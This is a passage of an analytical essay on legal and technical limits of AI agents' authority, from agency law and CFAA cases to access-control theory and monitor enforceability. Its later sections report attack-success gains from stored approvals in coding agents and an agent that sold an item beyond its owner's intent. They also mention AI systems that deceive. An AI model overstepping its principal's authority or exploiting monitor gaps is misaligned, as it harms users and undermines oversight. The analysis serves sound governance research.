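In *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016), the Ninth Circuit had been stricter about access to a site that requires a login. The case has since figured in Amazon's dispute with Perplexity over the Comet browser.

In *NRA Group v. Durenleau*, Nicole Durenleau, a compliance executive at a debt collection firm, was ill with COVID-19 and could not reach her work computer remotely. She asked a colleague, Jamie Badaczewski, to log in to it and send her a spreadsheet of passwords, according to Casemine's *Third Circuit Cabins CFAA to Code‑Based Hacking*. The firm sued both women. In August 2025, the Third Circuit ruled that employees with legitimate access to company systems don't violate the CFAA by breaking workplace computer policies unless there is "evidence of code-based hacking", according to the law firm Sidley's *Van Buren in Action* (2025).

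For current employees in the Third Circuit, this ruling nearly settles the question in the eighth footnote. In its *Application to Recall and Stay Mandate to Justice Alito* (2025), NRA Group objected that the ruling barred all employer claims based on current employees' breaches of computer-use policies, contrary to the Act's wording. It also argued that Badaczewski had exceeded her authorization by using someone else's password. Kerr's rule would favor Badaczewski because she logged in for Durenleau and at her request, like the assistant who collected his students' work. She would be hard to distinguish from Rich under a rule based only on whose name was on the account.

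Justice Alito denied the firm's application in January 2026, and the Supreme Court declined to review the case on March 30, as Mealey's reported in *High Court Denies Debt Firm's Petition In CFAA Suit Against Ex-Workers* (2026). Declining to hear a case doesn't affirm the lower court's decision, so courts elsewhere remain free to hold that a policy can make access unauthorized.

The Tenth Circuit has weakened one argument for the gate reading. Barrett had argued that the Act's definitions of "damage" and "loss" focus on technological harm, which suits a law against hacking better than a law against misusing information. McCarthy (2026), in *Tenth Circuit Broadens CFAA ‘Loss’ Beyond Technological Harm*, describes the decision in *Moxie v. Nielsen* as extending "loss" beyond such harm. He sees it as part of a growing disagreement among courts over questions *Van Buren* left open. The decision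 concerns which losses count in a lawsuit, so it doesn't directly change when access is unauthorized.

### The British approach

Under Britain's Computer Misuse Act 1990, a person's access to a program or data is unauthorized if they aren't entitled to control access of that kind and don't have consent from someone who is. The basic offense also requires the person to know that the access is unauthorized.

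An early English case came out much like *Van Buren*. In *DPP v Bignell* (1997), two police officers had an operator look up cars on the police national computer for private reasons. The High Court held that they had not committed the offense of unauthorized access, partly because they had authority to obtain data of that kind.

The House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, rejected this reasoning two years later in a case about extraditing a man named Allison to the United States. Joan Ojomo, a credit analyst at American Express in Florida, could open any customer's account but was authorized to open only those assigned to her. She opened others and passed the information to Allison and his associates, who used it to forge cards and withdraw money. Lord Hobhouse held that authority to view some accounts did not extend to similar ones, and that she needed consent to access the particular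 data she obtained.

Ojomo might well not have violated the CFAA under the Third Circuit's approach, since she had legitimate access to the system and no technical barrier stopped her. The British judges found her access unauthorized because her employer had not consented to it. Their ruling is less clear about a case like *Van Buren*, in which a person may open a particular record for some purposes but not others. Lord Hobhouse thought the result in *Bignell* was probably right anyway, because the operator who ran the searches had acted within his authority when he responded to officers' requests.

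The knowledge requirement partly addresses the American worry about notice. An employee who has never heard of a restriction doesn't knowingly break it, so the law can recognize unwritten or non-technical limits without convicting her. The requirement offers less protection to an employee who knows that personal use is banned and reads the news anyway. Barrett made the same objection to relying on the CFAA's intent requirement.

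## Agency law and the view that the principal's expressed wishes set the limit

Notice mattered so much to the judges in these cases because a criminal conviction was at stake. Agency law mostly settles civil questions about who must perform a contract and who pays for a loss, so courts can consider what people told each other as well as what a computer let them do. Courts also have long experience with human agents who have more power than they are allowed to use. Tamar Frankel, an American scholar of fiduciary law (the law on people entrusted with others' affairs), observed in 1983 that a fiduciary is able to use delegated power for more purposes than she is permitted to. Kolt (2026), in *Governing AI Agents*, considers her remark a succinct statement of the problem with AI agents too.

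Agency law gives the strongest support to the fourth view, which holds that what a principal has conveyed to its agent limits what the agent may do.

### Actual authority

The standard American summary of agency law is the American Law Institute's *Restatement of the Law, Third, Agency* (2006), which courts often follow although it isn't a statute. Under section 2.01, an agent has actual authority if, when she acts, she reasonably believes that the principal wants her to act as she does, and her belief accords with what the principal has conveyed to her. Section 8.09 requires her to stay within that authority and to obey lawful instructions from the principal and anyone the principal designates.

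The principal's private wishes don't count under this definition. If the mailbox user tells a human assistant to delete all her newsletters while silently hoping to keep one, the assistant may delete that one too. The assistant's belief about what the principal wants must also be reasonable. Under instruction A, an assistant who sincerely mistook "which messages could I delete?" for an order to delete them would have no actual authority to do so.

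Giving someone access can indicate what they are permitted to do, because people convey their wishes through conduct as well as words. An assistant who receives the password to a user's email with no explanation might reasonably infer that he may read the mail. But if the user also tells him what she wants, her instructions can narrow what he may infer from having the password.

Authority can also end while access stays the same. Under section 3.09, it ends when circumstances should lead the agent to conclude that the principal would no longer agree to the act. Suppose that in the morning the user asks the assistant to delete emails, and at noon he reads a message from the company's lawyer telling all staff to preserve their email. The assistant should stop, even though the user hasn't withdrawn her request and the password still works. If she does withdraw it, the withdrawal takes effect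 once he has notice of it.

### Apparent authority

An outsider who deals with an agent usually can't find out what the principal told the agent in private. Section 2.03 therefore recognizes apparent authority, which lets an agent affect the principal's legal relations with an outsider who reasonably believes the agent has authority, if that belief is traceable to something the principal conveyed.

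| | Actual authority | Apparent authority |
|---|---|---|
| Whose belief counts | The agent's | The outsider's |
| What the belief must rest on | What the principal conveyed to the agent | What the principal conveyed to the outsider, directly or through others |
| Does the act bind the principal? | Yes | Yes |
| Did the agent have permission? | Yes | Not necessarily |

DeMott's *Agency Law in Cyberspace* describes an American case that shows how much a principal has to convey before someone has authority to act for it. Albert Arillotta arranged to buy old railcars from CSX, a railroad company, using an email address at a firm called Recovery Express. His check for about $116,000 bounced, and CSX tried to collect from Recovery Express. Giving him the address suggested some connection with the firm, but the court held that it did not convey authority to buy railcars. Otherwise, the judge reasoned,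 even a night watchman with a company address could commit the company to the same contracts as its president.

Edison's company, the defendant in *Kidd v. Thomas A. Edison, Inc.* (1917), sold recordings and hired singers for recitals that would show how accurate the recordings were. It allowed its agent to offer the singers only fees that depended on each recital's revenue, but he promised unconditional payment. The court held the company to his promise because unconditional payment was standard for recitals and the singers had no reason to suspect a limit.

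These cases suggest that authority is different from technical access. Recovery Express's mail system let Arillotta send the order, but that did not give him permission to buy railcars or the power to bind the firm. Edison's agent had no permission to promise unconditional fees, but his promise bound the company because of the position it had given him.

### A $900 order under a $600 limit

Suppose a company tells its buyer, Dana, to spend at most $600 on a printer. She orders one for $900 in the company's name. The company's owner had earlier told the supplier that Dana runs purchasing. Anyone else would pay only $700 for the printer.

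Dana had no actual authority, since no reasonable reading of "at most $600" includes $900. But she had apparent authority, because the supplier could reasonably expect someone who runs purchasing to be allowed to buy a $900 printer, and this expectation came from the owner's statement. The contract is therefore between the company and the supplier. The company owes the supplier $900, the supplier owes the company a printer, and Dana owes the supplier nothing.

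She does owe the company for the loss she caused by exceeding her authority. This is not automatically the $300 by which she went over the limit. If the company resells the printer for $700, its loss is

$$\$900 - \$700 = \$200.$$

Now suppose the owner never spoke to the supplier, which had only Dana's word that she ran purchasing. An agent can't create apparent authority by her own claims, so the company isn't a party to the sale. The supplier still has a printer worth $700, but has lost the $200 it would have gained from a valid sale. Dana owes the supplier for that loss under the implied warranty of authority in Section 6.10. Someone who claims to contract for another person guarantees that she has the power to bind them, and owes damages if she doesn't. The warranty doesn't protect a supplier that knew she lacked authority, or one that she had told not to rely on that guarantee.

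If the company decides it wants the printer after all, it can ratify the purchase under section 4.01. This means accepting the purchase after the fact, so that it takes effect as if the agent had had actual authority. The company can ratify by telling the supplier, or by conduct that shows its consent, such as using the printer once it knows the price. It must accept the whole deal, so it can't keep the printer and pay $600, and it must act before the supplier withdraws.

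| | The owner said Dana runs purchasing | The supplier had only Dana's word | The supplier had only Dana's word, and the company ratifies |
|---|---|---|---|
| The company owes the supplier | $900 | Nothing | $900 |
| Dana owes the supplier | Nothing | $200 | Nothing |
| Dana owes the company | $200 | Nothing | Usually nothing |

If the company ratifies in the first case, it owes the supplier the same amount as before, because the contract already binds it. Ratification normally ends the company's claim against Dana, but there are exceptions, such as when the company ratifies only to avoid a further loss.

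In the first two columns, Dana bears the $200 loss if she can pay. If she can't, the company bears it in the first case and the supplier bears it in the second. Apparent authority therefore determines who bears the risk that the agent can't pay. It makes sense for the company to bear that risk when its owner caused the supplier's mistake.

Ratification changes the legal effects of Dana's order, but she still disobeyed an instruction when she placed it. Similarly, if the mailbox user discovers the deletions made under instruction A and says she doesn't mind, the assistant still had no authority when it deleted the messages. A developer measuring how often an assistant oversteps should count that case.

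### The cigars at the Victoria Hotel

Dana could bind the company because its owner had told the supplier something about her. English judges went further in *Watteau v. Fenwick*, decided in 1892 and reported in 1893. A man named Humble had transferred his beerhouse, the Victoria Hotel in Stockton-on-Tees, to a firm of brewers and stayed on as manager. His name remained on the license and above the door. The brewers allowed him to buy only bottled ales and mineral waters and were to supply everything else themselves. He nevertheless bought cigars and Bovril, a beef extract, on credit over several years. The seller, who had never heard of the brewers, sued them when he discovered that they owned the business.

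Humble had no actual authority to buy cigars. He had no apparent authority in the modern sense either, because the seller didn't know he was anyone's agent. Mr. Justice Wills still held the brewers liable. He reasoned that a principal is liable for every act within the authority "usually confided to an agent of that character", whatever private limits the principal has set. Otherwise a hidden owner could always use a secret instruction to defeat a seller's claim. In Hohfeld's terms, Humble had a power to bind the brewers without the privilege of using it.

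The decision has been widely criticized. Rogers, in *A Case harshly treated?*, lists the main complaints, including that the court overlooked an earlier case that went the other way. A senior English judge said in 1984 that he would be "extremely wary of applying this doctrine, if it exists", and in 1990 a court in British Columbia held that it was not part of the province's law. Rogers accepts that the reasoning was weak but defends the result, because the brewers had made Humble look like the owner and a ruling in their favor would have encouraged fraud. A hidden principal could hire a penniless agent, disown his purchases as unauthorized, and secretly share the goods with him.

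DeMott's *The Contours and Composition of Agency Doctrine* recounts a 1928 meeting at which the American lawyers drafting the first Restatement of Agency discussed a grocery manager whose principal had forbidden him to buy sugar. All the advisers agreed that the hidden principal should pay when the manager appeared to own the shop, although they gave different reasons. The second Restatement, published in 1958, generalized such cases into a doctrine called inherent agency power, which could make a principal liable even when the agent had neither actual nor apparent authority.

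That doctrine proved too broad. In 2000, an Indiana court used it to bind a company to a contract signed by its president, even though the other party knew from earlier deals that he needed the board's approval. The third Restatement dropped the doctrine and kept a narrower rule, under which hidden principals can't rely on instructions that give an agent less authority than an outsider would reasonably have expected if the principal had been known. DeMott led the drafting of that Restatement, so she is defending her own project's choice, but the Indiana case is a good reason for it.

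Wills and his critics agree that Humble wasn't allowed to buy the cigars, and differ only on whether the brewers should pay for them.

### Software as an instrument

All these rules assume that the agent is a person. According to a comment to section 1.04 of the Restatement, which Kolt quotes, a computer program cannot be an agent or a principal, and programs are "at present" instrumentalities of the people who use them. Kleinberger (2011) takes the same position in a textbook on agency, even for programs that serve as intermediaries. DeMott explains that an agent must be able to hold rights and owe obligations, which a program can't do. She compares a program that makes purchases to a typewriter or a fax machine.

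An employer isn't liable for harm an employee causes while on a "frolic" of his own, but DeMott rejects any comparison between that employee and a malfunctioning program. When a program malfunctions, even in a way nobody could have anticipated, the user is in the same legal position as if any other instrument had failed.

If Dana were a program, the supplier wouldn't need to prove that she had apparent authority, because her order would count as the company's own. The company would be bound even if it showed that it had told the program to spend at most $600, although ordinary contract law might help it if the supplier should have realized that the order was a mistake. The company also couldn't recover $200 from the program, and at best would have a claim against the vendor.

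American legislation on electronic commerce follows the same approach, although it uses the word "agent." The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which nearly every state has adopted, defines an "electronic agent" as a program or other automated means that someone uses to initiate an action or respond to messages without a person's review. Under section 14, such programs can form a contract even if no individual knew of their actions or the resulting terms. The official commentary calls the program a tool of the person who uses it. The Act therefore helps determine whether a contract exists, but not whether the program did what its user wanted.

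In the best-known decision about a chatbot, the small-claims case *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal also treated the chatbot as part of its owner's equipment. After a grandmother's death, Jake Moffatt asked the airline's chatbot about reduced fares for bereaved relatives. It replied that customers could apply within 90 days of the date on their ticket, even if they had already traveled. The reply linked to a page with the real policy, which excluded applications after the trip. Moffatt paid full fare and applied within the 90 days, but the airline refused a refund.

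Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal member, Christopher Rivers, took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called it a "remarkable submission". He held that the chatbot was part of the airline's website and that the airline was responsible for everything on the site. He awarded Moffatt C$650.88 in damages, plus interest and fees.

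The award was based on negligent misrepresentation. The airline owed Moffatt a duty of care, failed to take reasonable care that its chatbot was accurate, and caused a loss when Moffatt reasonably relied on the chatbot's answer. Rivers made no finding that the chatbot had actual or apparent authority to change the fare policy, which limits the case as a precedent for AI agents. Apparent authority can bind even a careful principal, whereas a company that had taken reasonable care with its chatbot might have defeated Moffatt's claim. Hedley (2024), in *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*, also cautioned fellow legal scholars that the case was a low-level decision with superficial analysis.

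### Arguments for and against the analogy

Many scholars think the comparison with a fax machine is outdated. Kolt notes that the words "at present" allow for a different rule later, and that the Restatement cites only one article for its position. That article described a program as simply responding to its programming and its surroundings. Kolt considers this inaccurate for systems that can deceive people or strategically withhold information. Matthew Scherer argues that agency law is well suited to autonomous software because it already accounts for agents using discretion and sometimes doing the opposite of what they were told.

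Others reject the analogy. Anthony Bellia wrote in 2001 that if bots had actual authority, the resulting relationship would be unrecognizable as one between principal and agent. Shawn Bayern thinks agency law needlessly complicates the response to unexpected behavior by algorithms. Simon Chesterman raises the most practical objection, which is that a principal isn't liable for acts beyond an agent's actual and apparent authority, so agency law stops being useful exactly when an AI system escapes its user's control. Responsibility would then seem to fall on the system itself, which has no money to pay damages.

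Chesterman's objection is a strong reason to keep treating software as an instrument when outsiders suffer a loss. If the company in the printer example could argue that the program had exceeded its authority, the supplier might be left with a claim against a program. But actual authority can still be the test of what an agent may do for its own principal. A court could hold the company to the $900 order because the program is its tool, and the company could still say that the program overstepped because the company had told it to spend at most $600.

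The recent work mostly uses agency law in this second way. Kolt uses it to analyze AI agents and doesn't examine how courts should apply it to them. Desai and Riedl (2026), in *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents*, reject applying the law directly but treat it as "a specification of harms to avoid and goals to meet" for software engineers. They rely partly on APIs, the interfaces through which programs send each other requests, to keep agents from taking unauthorized actions. They also propose adding an agent's duties of loyalty, including the duty to avoid conflicts of interest, to the values that developers train models to follow.

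The first of these proposals again relies on access controls. A supplier's interface could reject orders over $600, but a mail service still wouldn't receive the user's instruction. The duty of loyalty is more useful for interpreting instructions. If a user tells an assistant to order printer paper without naming a shop, the assistant shouldn't treat her silence as permission to buy it at a higher price from its own vendor's store.

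Borrowing the standard doesn't provide a way to enforce it. Like Shajari, Kolt doubts that the sanctions that restrain people would work on AI agents, and he expects the agents' speed and scale to make them hard to monitor. He therefore argues for new technical and legal infrastructure, including clearer rules on which developers, operators and users are liable.

### What a reasonable reading requires

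Kolt's example of the difficulty is an instruction to make $1 million on a retail web platform within a few months from a $100,000 investment. The user doesn't say which platform to use, what to sell or how to market it. Under section 2.02 of the Restatement, actual authority covers the acts a principal names and those "necessary or incidental" to her objectives. The agent must reasonably infer what she wants from her words, her conduct and the situation she has put the agent in. Even when her words are detailed and clear, the agent has to decide what to do when the time comes to act.

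For a given act $a$ at time $t$, let $m_t$ be everything the principal has conveyed to the agent so far and $k_t$ the other circumstances of which the agent has notice. In simplified form, the standard is

$$\text{may}(a,t) \iff \text{a reasonable agent, given } m_t \text{ and } k_t, \text{ would believe that the principal wants } a.$$

This leaves out the agent's actual belief, which section 2.01 also requires. The omission is probably an advantage when the agent is software. Kolt notes that what AI agents "know" is still an open scientific question, and Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin have proposed that the law judge AI agents by objective standards because they lack intentions.

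The formula gives a more precise answer about the expense receipt deleted under instruction B. If nothing available to the assistant suggested that the user still had a claim to file, it could reasonably assume the receipt was an old one, and the deletion was an authorized mistake. If it had just read her note saying "expenses due Friday", it exceeded its authority by deleting the receipt. The two cases differ only in $k_t$, since the token, the instruction and the deleted message are the same.

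The standard also helps with the case where a stranger emails the assistant demanding that it delete the lawyer's thread. The stranger is neither the principal nor someone she has designated to give instructions, so the email can't add to $m_t$. The email is only information, and a reasonable assistant wouldn't take it as evidence of what the principal wants.

An agent limited only by technical controls can try an action and stop if the system blocks it. An agent held to this standard has to stop in some cases where the system would let it continue, such as when it has finished its list of suggestions under instruction A. It also has to notice when new circumstances end its authority. When an instruction is unclear, it may have to ask, although each question takes up some of the time the principal hoped to save. Kolt suggests training agents to be uncertain about their principals' goals,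 which would make them more likely to ask for clarification. But an assistant that asked about each of the 300 messages would be useless, even though each question would be reasonable on its own, so it also has to judge which questions are worth asking.

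## Whether any access policy can state everything a principal intends

An assistant would need less judgment about when to ask if its user could state in advance everything she wants, in a form the mail service could apply. People often conflate four arguments that she can't. Only the argument that no contract covers every case is directly about what a policy can state. The others are that no algorithm can always predict how rights will spread, that a program watching an agent can enforce only some kinds of rule, and that a log doesn't reveal the purpose of an action. These three are about predicting, enforcing and auditing a policy.

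### Predicting where a right will spread

Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman (1976), in *Protection in Operating Systems*, described a computer's permissions as a table, now usually called an access matrix, with a row for each user or program, a column for each file or other object, and rights in the cells. A fixed set of commands can change the table. For example, one lets a file's owner add "read" to another user's cell, and another creates a new file. Before sharing a file, an owner would like to know whether somebody she doesn't trust could end up with access to it. This is an example of the safety problem, which is to determine whether any sequence of commands, starting from a given table, can put a particular right into a cell that lacked it.

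They proved that no algorithm can answer this question for every system. The proof constructs commands that imitate a Turing machine, an abstract computer that reads and writes symbols on an endless tape. Each square of the tape becomes a user in the table, and the symbol on it becomes a right that this user holds over itself. Another right marks the machine's current state and position. Each move corresponds to one command, which creates a new user if the machine reaches a new square. The right for the machine's final state appears in the table exactly when the machine reaches that state. No algorithm can predict for every Turing machine whether it will reach its final state, so none can predict the spread of rights in every system.

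The problem is decidable for some simpler systems. Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman's 1976 paper gave an algorithm for systems in which each command makes only one change. The problem is also decidable if no command can create users or objects, although the computation could take impractically long. *Foundational Results*, a chapter of the textbook *Computer Security: Art and Science*, mentions a system that Jones, Lipton and Snyder presented the same year, for which the problem can be solved in time proportional to the system's size. In *The Foundational work of Harrison-Ruzzo-Ullman Revisited*, Tripunitara and Li later corrected two errors in the 1976 paper, including one in its analysis of single-change commands. The undecidability result still stands.

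This result shows that it can be hard to work out what access a set of commands will eventually allow, even when every command is fully explicit, as in the proof. It doesn't show that intentions are impossible to write down. A user can state in one sentence that nobody outside her company should ever read a file, yet be unable to confirm that the company's sharing rules guarantee it. The practical solution is to choose simpler rules. Harrison and colleagues similarly concluded that people who verify operating systems must consider restricted or individual cases.

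### What a monitor can stop in time

Schneider (2000), in *Enforceable Security Policies*, asked which rules a program can enforce by monitoring another program and stopping it when it is about to break one. Firewalls and most access controls work this way. Such a monitor can base its decisions on what has happened so far in one run, but not on what will happen later or what would have happened in a different run.

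Let $\sigma$ be a run, $\sigma[..i]$ its first $i$ steps, and $\hat P(\sigma)$ the statement that the run obeys the rule. Schneider showed that the monitor can enforce the rule exactly only if, for every run $\sigma$,

$$\neg \hat P(\sigma) \;\Rightarrow\; \exists i\; \forall \tau:\; \neg \hat P(\sigma[..i]\,\tau),$$

where $\tau$ is any way the run might continue. In words, every run that breaks the rule must do so by some definite step, after which nothing can repair it. "Never delete a message from the lawyer" passes this test because the deletion itself breaks the rule.

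A monitor can never determine that an assistant has failed to follow the instruction "Reply to my accountant," because the assistant could always reply later. Adding a deadline of 5 p.m. on Friday lets the monitor detect a failure, but stopping the assistant then doesn't get the accountant a reply.

A monitor cannot enforce a restriction on information flow either, but for a different reason. Suppose the user wants nothing in the lawyer's thread to influence what outsiders learn. The assistant reads the thread and then offers a supplier a meeting on Thursday. The offer reveals something if the assistant chose Thursday because the thread mentions a court hearing on Wednesday, but nothing if it would have offered Thursday whatever the thread contained. The monitor sees the same steps in both cases, which differ only in what the assistant would have done if the thread had been different. A monitor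 can enforce a stricter rule, such as one of Schneider's examples, which forbids sending anything after reading a file. That rule prevents the leak but also blocks harmless messages.

Schneider's limit applies to monitors that can only halt a program. Ligatti, Bauer and Walker (2005), in *Enforcing Non-safety Security Policies with Program Monitors*, proved that monitors can enforce more rules if they can also hold back actions or insert new ones. Suppose every deletion must eventually be logged. A monitor that can only halt the assistant must either forbid a deletion or risk that it is never logged. A monitor that can also hold back actions can delay the deletion until the assistant writes the log entry, then let both through.

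Rules about finishing a task or keeping a secret are easy to state, so these results limit which rules can be enforced, not which can be stated. They also don't explain why instruction B, to delete the messages the user no longer needs, is so difficult. If the assistant deletes a message she still needs, it breaks her rule at a definite step, and a monitor that knew which messages she needed could stop it there.

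### One log, two purposes

Many privacy rules restrict the purpose for which people may use information. HIPAA, the US medical privacy law, allows hospital staff to use a patient's record for treatment but not for gossip. Tschantz, Datta and Wing (2011), in *On the Semantics of Purpose Requirements in Privacy Policies*, observed that earlier enforcement methods assumed someone had already labeled each action with its purpose. They proposed instead that an action is for a purpose if the person chose it while planning to achieve that purpose. They developed the work further in *Formalizing and Enforcing Purpose Restrictions in Privacy Policies* (2012).

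Their main example is a hospital physician who also owns a private practice that uses X-rays to test for bone damage. He sends a patient's record to his own practice and says he did it to reach a diagnosis, but an auditor suspects he did it for the money.

The auditor builds a model of the physician's choices. It contains the possible states of the patient and the record, the actions open to the physician, the chance of each result, and a score for how well each action serves treatment. She then works out which plans would earn the highest expected score. Let $B(p)$ be the set of logs that a best plan for purpose $p$ could produce, leaving out plans with redundant steps. If $\ell$ is the physician's actual log and treatment is the only purpose allowed, the auditor can conclude that he broke the rule when

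$$\ell \notin B(\text{treatment}).$$

This would be true if he sent the record before taking the X-ray, because his practice can't use a record without an X-ray, or if the X-ray had already made the diagnosis obvious. But if his practice offered the best available test, the log is equally consistent with treatment and with profit. The auditor can sometimes rule out a permitted purpose, but she can't establish that it was the physician's real one. Similarly, the log of Van Buren's license-plate search would have looked the same if he had run it for an investigation.

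The method also assumes that people plan well. A physician who orders a useless test out of incompetence would appear to be pursuing a forbidden purpose. Tschantz and colleagues acknowledge that people usually pursue several purposes at once, which makes it harder to say which one an action served.

Jafari, Safavi-Naini and Sheppard, in *Enforcing Purpose of Use via Workflows*, propose a partial solution that uses workflows, the set sequences of steps an organization follows. A request for a patient's record is more likely to be for treatment if it comes at the right step of an open case. The method suits a hospital better than a mailbox, where the user has no fixed workflow.

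A purpose restriction can therefore be clearly stated even when the record of an agent's actions doesn't show whether it complied. An AI agent may write out its plan, which gives an auditor more evidence than a police officer's search log does, but the plan may not be the real reason for the action.

### Gaps in contracts and policies

Only the argument from incompleteness concerns whether a principal's intentions can be fully stated. The British legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart argued that general rules have an "open texture", meaning that their words settle some cases but not others. A ban on vehicles in a park plainly covers cars, but it is unclear whether it covers roller skates. An instruction to delete old newsletters has the same problem if the mailbox contains a monthly bulletin from a child's school.

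Economists describe a related problem in contracts. An ideal contract would specify what each side must do in every possible situation, but real ones rarely do. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) gives the example of a seemingly complete agreement to deliver 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday for $200. The parties probably don't intend the buyer to pay for rotten peas, or the seller to deliver after a hurricane has destroyed the crop, but the agreement doesn't state these exceptions.

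They list several reasons for such gaps. People can't foresee every situation, and covering the ones they do foresee takes time. The parties leave out some facts because a court couldn't verify them at reasonable cost. They may also leave a gap on purpose, expecting to renegotiate when they know more. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield argue that reward functions, the scoring rules used to train some AI systems, are incomplete for similar reasons. They call errors in these functions "routine, predictable, and largely unavoidable".

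Incomplete contracts still work well enough for most purposes, because law and custom supply the missing terms. A mover paid for each box she carries across a room will walk around a vase in her path, even though her contract doesn't mention vases. She knows she might have to pay for the vase or lose her job if she breaks it, and she would probably feel bad about it. A robot rewarded only for moving boxes would ignore the vase. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield don't think designers can write down all the missing norms in advance, and they conjecture that AI systems will need some way to consult norms outside their reward functions.

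The argument is theoretical, and the vase example is dated, since a current language model planning the move would probably mention the vase. But an access policy is still much like the robot, because it contains only the terms somebody wrote. A court can also hear evidence about a gap in a contract months later, whereas a mail service has to allow or refuse a deletion at once. Programs that check each action against the task are meant to supply the missing terms before that decision.

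### Ten facts and twenty tools

One reason for gaps is the sheer number of cases. Suppose an agent has 20 tools, and the right decision about each depends on ten yes-or-no facts, such as whether a message is old, whether it has an attachment, and whether the user still needs it. The ten facts can combine in $2^{10} = 1{,}024$ ways, so a complete table would have

$$1{,}024 \times 20 = 20{,}480$$

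entries. Nobody would fill in such a table by hand.

Nobody has to write out every entry, because a default can fill most of them. The user could refuse everything except reading, then add a rule that allows deletion when a message is old and has no attachment. That rule fixes two facts and leaves the other eight free, so it fills $2^8 = 256$ entries at once. Real policies work like this, so the number of combinations is a weak objection to them.

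A default doesn't help with a fact the system never sees. Suppose the system can check nine of the ten facts but not whether the user still needs the message. Let $o(s)$ be what it can observe in situation $s$. Any policy it applies has to give the same answer in two situations that look the same to it:

$$o(s_1) = o(s_2) \;\Rightarrow\; \pi(s_1) = \pi(s_2),$$

where $\pi(s)$ is the policy's answer. If $s_1$ is an old receipt she has finished with, and $s_2$ is one she needs for an expense claim, she wants different answers. Refusing both leaves clutter in the mailbox, and allowing both loses a receipt she needs. The default determines which mistake the system makes, but no number of additional rules can prevent both.

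Even so, her intention can be stated in a few ordinary words, as in "Delete the messages I no longer need." A policy can also require the agent to ask her for the missing fact, which is much like the planned renegotiation in a contract.

### What happens when users write the rules

*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) tested whether people use rules to settle such decisions in advance. In the study, 113 American participants who did not work in software each supervised a simulated assistant through a scripted day of email, travel and errands. Eleven of the assistant's 18 actions were necessary for the assigned tasks. The other seven, such as buying $12 of travel insurance or reading recent bank transactions, went beyond them.

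One group approved or refused every action. A second group approved or refused only the ten actions a model had flagged, which included all seven that went too far. The third group wrote four rules before the day began, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things, and reading private information.

| | Approved every action | Model flagged actions | Wrote their own rules |
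|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Overreaching actions blocked | 60% | 54% | 40% |
| Approval rate when asked about an overreaching action | 40% | 46% | 67% |
| Prompts per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Average time spent, including writing rules | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds |

After adjustment, the people who wrote rules blocked 20.1 percentage points less overreach than those who approved every action (95% confidence interval 8.1 to 32.1). They also blocked 14.5 points less than the group with the model, but that difference was no longer statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. All three groups let the assistant complete nearly all the necessary actions.

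Most of the rules postponed the decision. Participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, "never" for 16 and "allow" for 10. Of the 148 overreaching actions that went ahead in this group, participants had approved 133 when the assistant asked, and the other 15 ran automatically.

The breadth of the categories explains part of this. A rule that forbade all spending would have blocked the airport ride the task required. But every action that read private information was overreach, so choosing "never" for that category would have blocked nothing the task required, yet only 10 of 35 participants chose it. Participants couldn't have known this when they wrote the rule, so "ask" was a reasonable choice.

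The result is harder to interpret because Yan measured overreach against tasks the researcher had assigned. A participant who approved the travel insurance may have wanted it, and if the trip had been her own, her approval would have authorized the purchase. The study is therefore better evidence that people avoid committing themselves in advance than that policies misstate what they want. No real money or data was at stake, and the three designs differed in several ways besides who wrote the rules. Yan also recruited some of the third group after random assignment had ended, although the result was similar among participants from the initial randomized sample.

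### Approvals that outlast their context

Agents often store a user's answer to a permission request so they don't have to ask again. In *When Consent Outlives Context*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) examined how eight widely used coding agents do this. Codex stores a rule that matches the beginning of a command, Gemini CLI the base command, Goose the name of the tool, and OpenCode the exact command. The other four, Cline, Continue, OpenHands and Aider, use settings, approvals that last for one conversation, or rules that refuse an action. The study found that approvals across these systems could outlast the task or session in which the user gave them.

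Suppose a programmer approves a command that runs her project's tests. If she later opens a stranger's project, the same command may run the stranger's code. The stored rule still allows the command, but she approved it because she trusted the first project.

The researchers measured how much stored approvals help an attacker by running each attack twice, once with no stored approvals and once with approvals a user had legitimately given during earlier, harmless tasks. In 508 cases from AgentDojo, run with six models and a simulated version of the agents' approval rules, stored approvals raised the attack success rate by up to 35.1 percentage points. In 55 cases with the real Codex, Gemini CLI and Goose, the average increase was 24.9 points.

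The researchers chose the earlier tasks to produce the approvals each attack needed, so these numbers show what a prepared attacker could achieve, not how often ordinary use leaves dangerous approvals behind. The problem is partly fixable. A system can't observe why a programmer trusted a project, but it can record which project she was in, and OpenCode already limits its stored approvals to one project. A system could also record a fingerprint of the script she approved and ask again if the script changes.

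A stored permission can also allow more than the user understood when granting it. Mint, an Indian business newspaper, reported that in September 2026 Meta's Muse agent accepted a $600 offer for a keyboard that the technology reviewer Matt Robb was selling, and gave the buyer his pickup address. Robb later realized he had set the permission to "Always", but he had thought Muse would still ask him before accepting an offer. Meta said the agent had not breached its privacy controls, but that the company would make the prompt clearer.

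Meta and Robb could both be right, since the recorded permission covered the sale but he hadn't meant to authorize it. The case shows that a policy can fail to match its author's intention even when the intention is simple. It doesn't show that no policy could have stated what he wanted. "Ask me before accepting an offer" is a short rule about an event the software can recognize, and a better prompt might well have produced it.

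### Good enough and reversible

A defender of access policies can accept all this and reply that a policy doesn't have to state everything, as long as it gets most cases right and makes the remaining mistakes easy to reverse. Contracts are useful despite their gaps, and a mailbox policy may be too if it has the agent move messages to the trash, where the user can recover them. Yan similarly suggests that for reversible actions, the agent could start a short countdown and then proceed unless the user cancels, with the option to undo the action afterward.

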